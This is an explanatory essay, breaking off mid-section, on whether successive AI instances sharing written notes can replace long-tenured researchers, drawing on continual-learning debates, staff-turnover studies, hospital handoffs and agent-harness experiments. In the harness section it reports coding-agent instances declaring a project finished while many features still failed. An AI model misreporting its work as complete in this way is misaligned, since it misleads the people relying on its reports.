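# Whether many short-lived AI instances with shared documentation can replace long-tenured researchers

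## What is the claim, and what is it a reply to?

Several AI companies hope that AI systems will take over AI research, the work of designing, running and interpreting the experiments that lead to better models. Such a project can run for months, and the person running it learns things an outsider wouldn't know, such as which results to trust, which ideas have already failed, and why the code is written in an odd way. Current AI models don't build up this kind of knowledge from one session to the next. Some people conclude that AI can't take over long research projects until models learn on the job. Others reply that this may not matter if each new copy of the model has good enough notes from earlier copies.

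### Why a new session starts from nothing

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a network of simple units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. They store what the model has learned before a user types anything. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026).

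A released model can still pick things up from the text in its context window, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once, made up of the instructions, any files, and everything the model has written during the session. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several models have windows of one to two million tokens, and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave an early example of in-context learning in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview of February 2026. Someone gives the model a list of house prices and floor areas, and the model continues the pattern, in effect doing linear regression on figures it has never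 seen.

An instance is one running copy of a model. It starts with the model's weights and whatever text someone puts into its context window, and it lasts for one session. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights, all identical until they read different text. What an instance learns in its context window is lost when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who writes a paper with a model and has to put that paper into the window again to get help with the follow-up. The workaround is to keep notes. When Claude seems to remember a user, software has stored earlier chats in a separate database, and the new instance looks them up.

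Developers avoid continually changing a model's weights partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, often suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A month's record of one person's job is also very little to train on. The missing ability is usually called "continual learning", which can mean lasting improvement from experience during use, by whatever means, or, more narrowly, a change to the weights. A fair amount of the disagreement below comes from people using the term in different senses.

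### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In June 2025 Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that what keeps AI out of most jobs is this missing ability to learn, more than any shortage of intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

His evidence came from his own business. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These are short, text-only tasks, and he gave the models five out of ten. The score bothered him less than the lack of improvement. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what his audience liked, and he had no way to help a model improve like that. People are useful at work, he wrote,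 mainly because of "their ability to build up context, interrogate their own failures" and pick up small improvements with practice.

He granted that models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but they got better after he rewrote those paragraphs. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

Patel also considered whether written summaries could solve the problem. When a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, outgrows its context window, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Patel found that after compaction the tool would often reverse an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work is text, and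 compared the approach to teaching the saxophone by giving each beginner the previous beginner's notes.

He still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. But he thought that if progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

Patel was writing about transcripts and video editing, but the argument also applies fairly well to research. A researcher six months into a project on why a training method becomes unstable in large models might know that two of last autumn's runs used a faulty data file, that one of the evaluations scores every model too high, and that an experiment nobody wrote up ruled out a colleague's favourite explanation. She would also have a sense, which she might struggle to defend, of which of next week's ten possible experiments are worth the computing time. The research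 organisation Epoch AI lists research intuitions among the things that continual learning would help AI systems develop. A new instance starts with knowledge of far more published literature than she has ever read, but none of what she learned on the project.

### The reply

The reply is that the project's files can hold this knowledge, so no single worker has to. The 2026 essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the fullest description of how this would work. An instance does a task, keeping everything it learns in its context window. Before it stops, it writes a few short notes that every later instance will see at the start, such as that the company prefers German or which folder holds the documentation. It also writes a long account of what it did and learned, which stays on disk for later instances to consult when they need it.

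The writer already runs private software projects this way and finds that it works, but not especially well yet, probably because the notes are hard to write. An instance has to work out which of its knowledge came from its context window and which came from its weights, because a fresh copy will already have what is in the weights. It then has to guess how the copy will interpret the note. The essay proposes training models to do this by scoring them on how well later instances perform with their notes. The proposal is a sketch that the writer had not tested.

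Set out as premises, each with the question that tests it, the reply looks like this:

1. Workers can write down the useful part of accumulated context, meaning what they have learned about a project by working on it. How much of the work does a written handoff pass on, and what do experienced researchers know that their documents leave out?
2. A fresh instance can read that record and use it. Can a model with fixed weights learn new ideas from notes, or only new facts?
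3. The reading is cheap enough. How much of each session goes on catching up?
4. Several instances can divide the work between them. What does it cost to coordinate them?
5. Organisations show that the arrangement works, because staff leave, successors take over from the files, and the organisation carries on. Do organisations that survive turnover really support this?

Long projects that teams of fresh agents have attempted put the first four to the test together.

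How much of the list the argument needs depends on the kind of replacement. In sequential replacement, one instance follows another and inherits its files, which works if the notes are good, usable and quick to read. Parallel replacement puts many instances on the project at once. This is meant to be faster, but it also requires the work to be divisible. Unlike a single researcher, the instances learn different things at the same time, and none of them has the others' findings until someone writes them down and the rest read them. The comparison with staff turnover in organisations is evidence for the steps in the argument rather than a step itself, so the notes might still work even if the comparison turned out to be a bad one.

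One long-lived worker and a chain of short-lived ones are also less different than they seem. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats compaction and note-taking as functionally the same, because in both cases the model writes a compressed record that is all its successor will have. On that view, any session that fills its context window and continues from a summary is already replacing one instance with another on a small scale, and Patel's lost optimisation is an example of this going wrong.

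Suppose a laboratory takes a researcher off her project and has instances continue it from the files she left. The instances have "replaced" her if their results are as good as hers would have been, judged over the whole project rather than session by session, and if the cost and completion time are acceptable. The cost includes computing time, rediscovering what a predecessor already knew, and human supervision. A scheme can meet one of these three conditions and fail another. A chain of instances that each spend half their session rereading might match her results at double the cost. A hundred instances in parallel might finish in a week but miss an idea she would have had in her fifth month. Equal results matter most to whether research can resist automation, because a scheme that is merely expensive gets cheaper as computing does.

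All three tests concern a project, not a career. Notes can supply the right information, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that they don't make a model better at thinking. According to the essay, that happens only when the developer trains the next model, which then inherits the old notes. This limit may not matter much if new models arrive every few months, but a project would be in trouble if it needed its workers to become better researchers between releases.

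### Who holds what

Among prominent people, Amodei comes closest to making the reply. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it looks. By February 2026 he was suggesting that AI might not need it for most purposes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel complained that he couldn't help a model get better at a job the way he could help an employee. Amodei answered that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel said that coding is special because the codebase is an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei thought this supported his own view. He argued that if reading the codebase into its context window gives a model everything a new programmer would spend six months learning, then the model has learned on the job within that window.

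He was more careful about work in general. He said in-context learning resembles human on-the-job learning, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He thought this and the breadth of a model's trained knowledge might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he said he didn't know for sure. He also saw a good chance that developers would get a single model to learn continually within a year or two.

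Amodei sells the product in question, and his evidence was mostly an impression from inside his own company. The codebase example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Code records what the programmers settled on, but often omits what they tried first and why they dropped it. That kind of information was missing when Claude Code reversed Patel's optimisation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, answering Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested adding a comment to the code, as human programmers do, saying what the optimisation is and why to keep it. He admitted that he didn't know yet whether this worked. If it does, better notes would be enough to fix that particular failure.

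Patel has a different reply. An AI can read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and the firm can hire as many copies of a vetted model as it likes. Hiring a person is far more trouble, yet firms still do it, so Patel concludes that reading the files must leave something out. Amodei's explanation was that adoption is slow because of legal review, security checks, and managers having to persuade other managers. Firms would still be hiring people under either explanation, so the fact that they do doesn't by itself show which is right.

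Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic for reasons that don't depend on notes. Transformer quotes his prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, which would give models the ability they now lack. Patel also cites him and his colleague Trenton Bricken for the view that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on the tasks and training models on it. Training in advance would then make up for the missing ability.

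In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, written after Patel's June essay, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues against judging language models by whether they learn as humans do. He says they don't need to, just as the 737 didn't need to resemble a bird. He still expects systems built on language models to learn continually in their own way, as developers scale them up and the models get better at inferring context. His view is close to the premise that a fresh instance can use what it reads, though his support for it was largely a forecast of how good such systems would look within 18 months.

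Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's essay, including the value of learning on the job. But in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, he disputed that models differ in kind from people in this respect. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting from very few examples. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, and he called these "more like quantitative than qualitative issues". He also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle, since the programming agents of mid-2025 mostly failed because they were confused or were poor at acting on their own. He expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples. If he is right, Patel's argument is much weaker as applied to researchers.

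Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why companies were still training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets if a human-like learner was close. In 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he gave a strong version of the opposing case. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the money until six months in. If those six months fitted into the context window, nobody would need to change the model's weights. Nobody would need to write good notes either, since the instance could keep the whole record in context, though it would then have far more to read.

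He went on to reject this. He thinks the approach can't scale because the stored context grows with everything the model learns, and he argued that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, not by keeping every observation to hand. Of written handoffs he said, "I just don’t think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes." He suggested that at the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves, train the week's lessons back into its weights. That is much sooner than 2032, so he and Amodei disagree less about dates than about whether text in a context window can replace practice.

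No prominent advocate seems to have argued outright that new AI instances can take over from one another because employees do. Amodei and Lambert argue from what models can take in, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares its scheme to the human brain, not to a firm. Mowshowitz comes closest, arguing that many employees aren't profitable for years, that employers train them anyway, and that a comparable investment in setting up an AI might also pay off. The premise about organisations is therefore a reconstruction of an analogy that makes the reply sound plausible. It is still worth testing, because firms and laboratories have long carried on despite losing people.

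## Do organisations that survive staff turnover support the claim?

Most firms lose some staff every year and carry on, and on average the damage is hard to see. In *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies that compared firms' turnover with their results. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and −1 would mean that performance falls in perfect step as turnover rises. The link was stronger than elsewhere among managers (−.08), in manufacturing and transport (−.07), and where researchers measured performance by quality and safety (−.12). A correlation of −.12 means that turnover accounts for about 1.4% of the differences in performance between firms.

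Correlations like these can mislead in either direction, because failing firms drive people away and some firms improve by losing weak employees. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The chief executive of a large retail chain asked the managers of randomly chosen stores to do what they could to reduce quitting. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, but sales didn't change. This may mean that quits did the chain little harm, but the managers also spent less time on customer service, which could have cancelled out a real benefit.

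### Where set procedures help

The study that best fits the reply is also about shops. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) followed the US stores of a major retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the effect depended on what the paper calls process conformance, the extent to which managers try to reduce variation by holding staff to prescribed standards for each task. Turnover hurt stores with low conformance and did no measurable harm to those with high conformance.

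This is roughly what an advocate of written handoffs would hope for. The chain had worked out how to do the job and written it down, and where managers insisted on the standards, it mattered less who was doing the work. Parts of a research project are like this, such as launching a training run or checking a data file for duplicates. But a retail chain already knows how to stock a shelf when a new employee arrives, while a research team is still working out much of the right procedure.

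There also seems to be a limit to how much turnover a set procedure can absorb. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) tested the same idea on 30 divisions of one public agency. For tasks with high process conformance, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. An agency where everybody leaves would be far past that point, where there is no data.

Wartime shipbuilding used to be the standard example of an organisation forgetting what it had learned. American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and needed less labour per ship as they gained experience. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that this production knowledge faded quickly. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in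 what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a harder ship needs more hours, which can look like forgetting if the switch isn't recorded. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and he thinks the true rate may well be zero. The shipyards are therefore poor evidence that organisations forget. If anything, they slightly favour the claim, though building the same ship repeatedly is very different from research.

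### When an inventor dies

Studies of deaths come closer to research work. They also separate cause from effect fairly well, since an unexpected death is unlikely to result from how the team was doing.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor with the same birth year and the same number of patent applications at the time of the death. They then compared the co-inventors of the two groups, about 14,000 for the inventors who died and 13,000 for the living ones. Eight years after the death, the bereaved co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

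Jaravel and his co-authors found that colleagues who had never patented with the dead inventor suffered no comparable loss, so general disruption at the firm wasn't the cause. The loss was larger where the two had worked together more closely. It also fitted a model in which a partnership becomes more valuable over several joint projects as each inventor learns how to work with the other, but not one in which some pairs simply suit each other from the start. The survivors had lost something built up through joint work, and they hadn't rebuilt it with anyone else in eight years.

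The study measures the fortunes of individual inventors and doesn't follow their projects, so it is weaker evidence against the reply than it sounds. A firm might finish a project perfectly well while the surviving inventor's own career suffers. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) looked at this from the employer's side, using 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. It too found a lasting, moderate fall in patenting across all the surviving collaborators, but no fall among those who shared an employer with the dead inventor. These colleagues were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

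Poege and colleagues' explanation is that the employer gives the remaining collaborators more resources and better conditions so that they will keep the work going. They argue that a firm would rather do this than recruit, because an outsider is unlikely to know enough of what the dead inventor knew. The surviving collaborators learned some of it by working with the inventor. So corporate research can recover from losing an inventor, but on this account it relies on people who were already there, and a team of fresh instances has none.

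An employee's death seems to do more harm when the firm is trying something new. *Lost Knowledge and New Products* (Akerman and Holzheu, 2026) used Swedish employment records to identify which products each worker had experience of from earlier jobs. When a worker with average experience of a product died, the firm's chance of starting to make that product fell by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 27% of the usual rate. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that US startups that lost someone who had worked there in their first year had lower revenue and fewer staff for at least ten years. Losing someone who joined later caused only a small, temporary dip. A long research project is probably more like a startup or a new product than a shop with good manuals, so the reassuring results from retail may not apply.

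### Losing all the core developers

In every study so far, most of the people stayed. Open-source software comes closer to complete turnover. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and its change history, so a stranger who takes over the project starts with much the same material as a new AI instance would.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. To do this, they looked for the smallest group of developers who between them were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person. They treated a project as abandoned when every member of the group had made their last change at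 least a year before the project's most recent change.

This happened to 315 projects (16%), of which 128 (41%) survived. A project counted as surviving if at least one new developer took on enough of the code to join the core group. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one developer did.

The 41% survival rate probably understates what a willing successor could do, since many of these projects may have died because nobody wanted them. Avelino and colleagues surveyed people who had taken over a project, and the 33 who replied mostly did it because they were using the software themselves. The barrier they mentioned most often was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Three mentioned lack of experience. Missing documentation isn't among the reported barriers, although the survey didn't include people who tried to take over and gave up.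 A laboratory can assign an instance to a project and give it access the same day, so the two most common barriers wouldn't apply.

However, newcomers alone rescued only 41% of the surviving projects, which is about 52 projects, or one in six of those that lost their whole core. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left, and in another 7% some had. Even the newcomers may have had help. The typical surviving project had accumulated 32 developers by the time its core left, and some of the minor ones may still have been around to answer questions.

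Some of the departed developers also came back. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year rule, they found that 18% of core developers had at some point been away for more than a year and then returned. *Myth* (2024), a later paper on core developers, cites an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped completely for a year or more. Successors can also sometimes email the person who wrote the code.

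So one in six is the closest these figures come to a success rate for complete turnover, and it's rough. It mixes projects that strangers couldn't pick up with projects that no stranger wanted to, and it includes some where the strangers had some help. Survival also shows only that somebody resumed work on the code, which is little evidence of how well they understood it. Better evidence has to come from places where everyone hands over at once, such as hospital shifts, where researchers have run trials of medical handoffs. Known failures are the other source needed, such as the programs that the computer scientist Peter Naur described as outliving their teams, or Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that the United States forgot how to make.

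### Ten people and ten instances

In a ten-person research team that replaces two members a year, one at a time, each newcomer joins nine existing colleagues. If everyone is equally likely to leave, about half of the original team is still there after three years. In a well-run laboratory, each person who leaves also spends a few weeks working alongside their replacement.

Suppose a team has ten AI instances, all replaced every midnight. It goes through 3,650 individual handoffs a year, and at each one, no colleague remembers the previous day.

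Suppose each of the ten people holds a tenth of the project's unwritten knowledge, and each leaver takes half of their share with them. The human team then loses 10% of that knowledge in a year, and has all year to rediscover it. Suppose the ten instances do far better at each handoff and pass on 99% of what they know. If each day's team condenses everything it inherited into a new summary for the next, and nobody rediscovers anything, less than 3% of the original knowledge is left after 365 days. To do as well as the human team, the instances would have to lose no more than about 0.03% a night.

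That calculation overstates the losses under a sensible scheme, because nobody has to rewrite the whole record every day. If instances add to the files and leave the old entries alone, a finding from January is still there word for word in December. Each finding can then be omitted only once, when the instance that made it decides whether to record it, so a 1% omission rate stays at 1%. But the reader then has a year of entries to search. Repeated summarising keeps the reading short, but the losses compound. Patel's optimisation, described in the previous section, vanished in a single round of summarising.

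Three thousand handoffs would matter less if someone who remembered the earlier work could catch the mistakes. When a file records that an experiment failed, a colleague who was there at the time can add that a bug caused the failure and the experiment is worth another try. An entirely new team has to rely on the file. Checking it against the code and the raw results helps, but the team needs some reason to suspect the file first, so one wrong entry could mislead every later instance in the same way.

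People who stay also remember who knows what. Poege and colleagues count this as part of what a team loses when a member dies, along with knowing how to get at what the others know. It saves effort, since a newcomer doesn't need to learn why the evaluation code is odd if somebody can say "ask Maria". Instances need this kind of memory less, because none of them holds private knowledge after its session ends, and an index of the files can take its place. But an index only helps an instance that thinks to look something up, whereas Maria might see a newcomer about to use a faulty data file and stop them without being asked.

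### What instances have that new employees don't

Some of the human evidence, though, comes from harsher conditions than AI instances would face. The studies of deaths measure what happens when an expert disappears without warning and leaves no handoff. An instance can spend the last part of its session writing notes, and its employer can require it to. A crash or a full context window can cut a session off early, but writing notes throughout the session mostly solves that problem.

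Replacement is also quick, since an instance can read in minutes what might take a person weeks, and every copy of a model is equally capable. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated two ways in which ambulance companies lose experience, through staff leaving and through existing staff's skills getting rusty, and found a sizeable loss from rusty skills. A model with frozen weights doesn't get rusty, so anything a later instance lacks will be knowledge of the project rather than general skill.

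Copies of one model may also have less to learn about each other than two inventors do. If part of what Jaravel and his co-authors measured is the time it takes to get used to a partner's habits, copies might need less of it. They would also lose some of the benefit of collaboration, since inventors often work together because they know different things.

A laboratory could arrange for departing instances to overlap with their successors. It could replace its ten instances one at a time through the day, so that each new one starts with nine colleagues who already know the work. It could also, in a sense, bring an old instance back, which has no equivalent with human staff. The weights don't change, so if the software saved everything in the old context window, a new copy that reads it is in practically the same position as the old instance at the end of its session. A successor could then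 ask that copy what a confusing note meant.

Both methods have limits. An instance that stopped because its window was nearly full has little room left for questions, and a successor on day 300 has about 3,000 predecessors to choose from. Staggering the sessions avoids a clean break at any single handoff, but the whole team is still replaced by the next day. The ten people would take well over five years to turn over as thoroughly, and would do decades of work in that time. If a session does about a day's worth of a person's work, the instances would do ten days' worth before turning over completely. So for the same amount of work, the staggered team hands on its knowledge over a thousand times as often. Longer sessions would reduce that number directly, so the length of a useful session matters at least as much to the comparison as the quality of the notes.

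### How far partial turnover supports complete turnover

Organisations that survive turnover show that a project seldom depends on any one person, which counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument. German firms can lose an inventor without a visible drop in patenting among that inventor's colleagues, and it makes little difference who works in a shop with strict procedures. We wouldn't expect either result if six months of accumulated context were irreplaceable.

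These findings are much weaker evidence about a project that nobody stays on. Where the studies give a reason for an organisation's recovery, it is often the staff who remained, and the AI scheme would have no such staff. In the retail stores, the reason seems to have been the procedures instead, but those covered tasks that the company already understood. The evidence from organisations should probably make a reader who began with no view only slightly more confident that fresh instances can sustain a research project.

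The evidence applies much better if one experienced researcher stays on the project while the instances come and go, an arrangement laboratories may well prefer anyway. Turnover is then only partial, and she can catch errors in the shared documentation and remember why the team abandoned an idea. The instances replace her assistants in this arrangement, but the laboratory still needs a long-tenured researcher.

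## How much of the work does a written handoff pass on?

A new instance can see from the files of a half-finished project what its predecessor did, but often not why. The predecessor has to explain its reasons in a handoff note.

### What a good handoff contains

Suppose an instance has been investigating why a training method becomes unstable in large models, and its session is about to end. A usable note might look like this:

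- Goal: find out why training becomes unstable, because the laboratory wants to use this method for its next large model.
- Present state: six of the ten planned runs have finished and nothing is running now. The results are in summary.csv.
- Tried and failed: changing the weights by less at each step only delayed the instability (runs 2 and 3).
- Evidence: run 5, which started from smaller weights, stayed stable to the end. The log is in the run 5 folder.
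- Uncertain: run 5 also used a newer data file, so the data may explain the result.
- Next step: repeat run 5 with the old data file.

Knowing the reason for the goal helps a successor when circumstances change. If the laboratory cancels the large model, for example, the successor can ask whether the remaining runs are still worth the computing time.

If a handoff is vague about the present state, the successor can make expensive mistakes. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that can use software tools as well as write text) that has paid an invoice but hasn't yet sent the receipt. If the handoff doesn't make this clear, the successor may pay the invoice twice or never send the receipt. A research instance could waste far more money by repeating a large training run.

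The note should also record failed attempts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a new session will otherwise suggest an approach the user has already rejected. It also recommends listing each finished item with the file that proves it. *ESAA-Conversational* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) keeps the full conversation in one file and the decisions in another, each with its reason and a pointer to the messages behind it, so a successor can look up where a decision came from. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) would also include open commitments, such as a report that another agent is waiting for.

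These recommendations come from people building tools for coding agents. The recommendations mostly agree, but they are based on experience rather than measurement. Wang ran no benchmarks, and dos Santos Filho's only case study is the development of the tool itself.

### The hospital trial

Hospitals have tested structured handoffs. Doctors hand over all their patients at the end of a shift, and mistakes in the handoff can hurt people. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014) studied nine children's hospitals before and after they adopted a scheme called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong, and what to do if it does), and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

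Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as we'd expect if the new handoffs caused the improvement. The spoken part of the handoff still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The trial wasn't randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the reduction. Only six of the nine hospitals had a clear reduction individually. The hospitals introduced training, observation and feedback along with the new format, so the study can't show how much of the reduction came from the written document alone. I-PASS also includes a conversation, in which the incoming doctor can ask what "a bit unsettled overnight" meant. An instance usually has only the note, though it can check the note against the files.

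### Anthropic's session routine

Anthropic built that kind of check into its harness for long coding projects. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions, and starts new sessions. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

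The company's example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, its chat website. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of its strongest models, fell short on such requests in two typical ways, even with compaction. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next instance found half-written code with no explanation, and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to work again. Later in a project, a new instance would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished.

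To prevent this, the first session sets up the project without writing any features. It creates a script that starts the app, a progress file, and a git repository, which records every saved version of the code. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it and initially marked as failing. The list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 features, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply.

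Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, set out what each later session does:

1. It finds the project folder and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the start-up script and checks that the app still works.
3. It picks one feature that still fails.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code to the history and marks the feature as passing.
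6. If any features remain, the harness starts a new session with an empty context window.

Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end with a feature half-finished. The list helps keep an instance from declaring the job done too early, because the instance can see 90 features still marked as failing. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the team stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

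In this routine the successor doesn't have to take much on trust, because it can start the app and check what works. But the routine depends on someone being able to say at the start what the finished product should do. Nobody can write 200 pass-or-fail tests for an investigation into unstable training, because the results of the first few runs determine which questions to ask next. The list caused some trouble even in software, where Wilson said it could commit later sessions to design mistakes from the first one.

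### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic later dropped parts of this setup. *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon when it judged that its context window was nearly full. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness started a fresh instance with a structured handoff instead. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction. (In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson put this change one model later, at Opus 4.6.) With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped making the model build one feature at a time, and it still worked coherently for over two hours. They kept separate agents to plan the work and test the result.

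Compaction is also a kind of handoff, so this doesn't show that written handoffs fail. But it suggests that developers prefer to replace instances less often when they can. Fresh starts use extra tokens and time, and Anthropic thought they were worth it only while the old instance was getting worse at its job.

Anthropic has also become less willing to rely on whatever the departing instance chose to keep. *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that "it is difficult to know which tokens the future turns will need", so the company's hosted service stores a complete log of each session outside the context window. A successor can fetch any part of that log, including details the summary left out.

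Newer models also seem to write better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the files that two models kept while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town. It had written 31 files, two of them almost identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had 10 files in organised folders, including a file of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Sonnet 4.5 with compaction scored 43% whatever its compaction budget. Opus 4.5 scored 68% with the same setup, and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember. Some of it must come from the newer models being better at searching and playing games, and these figures don't separate that from the effect of better notes.

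In May 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process that it calls dreaming. According to the company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the process reviews past sessions for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and updates the stored notes. It therefore edits the notes using information from multiple sessions, whereas each instance writing them has seen only one.

### The Handoff Debt experiment

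In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) isolated the effect of the notes by keeping the half-finished work the same and changing only what the successor read about it. They used 75 tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. In each task, an agent gets the report and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it hasn't seen.

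Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, started every task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Not every run reached all three, and the 75 tasks gave 181 interruption points. At each one they froze the code and gave it to a successor, with one of four kinds of handoff:

- the repository only, meaning the code as Qwen left it
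- the full trace of everything Qwen had done and seen
- summary notes in ordinary prose
- structured notes with fixed fields, including the files changed, the last test and its result, remaining uncertainty, and a recommended next action

The successors were a new instance of Qwen and two other small open models, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral. Each model took over from all 181 points, once with each of the four handoffs, which made 2,172 runs. Every successor also received the original bug report and an instruction to check the notes before relying on them.

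KC and Budathoki measured effort in agent events (the agent's actions and their results) and in prompt tokens, which are all the tokens the model reads during the takeover. The model rereads the conversation so far at each step, so the same text counts many times.

| Successor | Handoff | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
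| Qwen | Full trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma | Full trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
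| Devstral | Full trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Giving a successor any account of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. All three successors showed these reductions, which persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated some of the takeovers three times.

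With only the repository (the first Qwen row), Qwen solved 84 of the 181 takeovers and typically read 1.63 million tokens. With summary notes (the third Qwen row), it solved 93 and typically read 602,000 tokens, or 63% fewer. These figures leave out the tokens used to write the notes, but that number is probably small, since the writer only had to read a trace of perhaps 20,000 tokens once.

The gain of nine solved tasks is less certain than the saving. With the notes, Qwen solved 16 tasks that it failed without them, but failed 7 that it solved without them. If the notes made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time. Gemma's gains from notes were smaller than Qwen's, and only Devstral's were large enough to be fairly sure of.

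Unfinished code alone seems to have saved a successor almost no effort. When Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each worked on the 75 tasks from the beginning, their median runs had 107, 49 and 167 events. When they took over Qwen's unfinished code without notes, the medians were 99, 49 and 175. This comparison is rough because some tasks have more interruption points than others. With summary notes, Qwen needed about half as many events as it did for a complete run.

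### Where the notes helped

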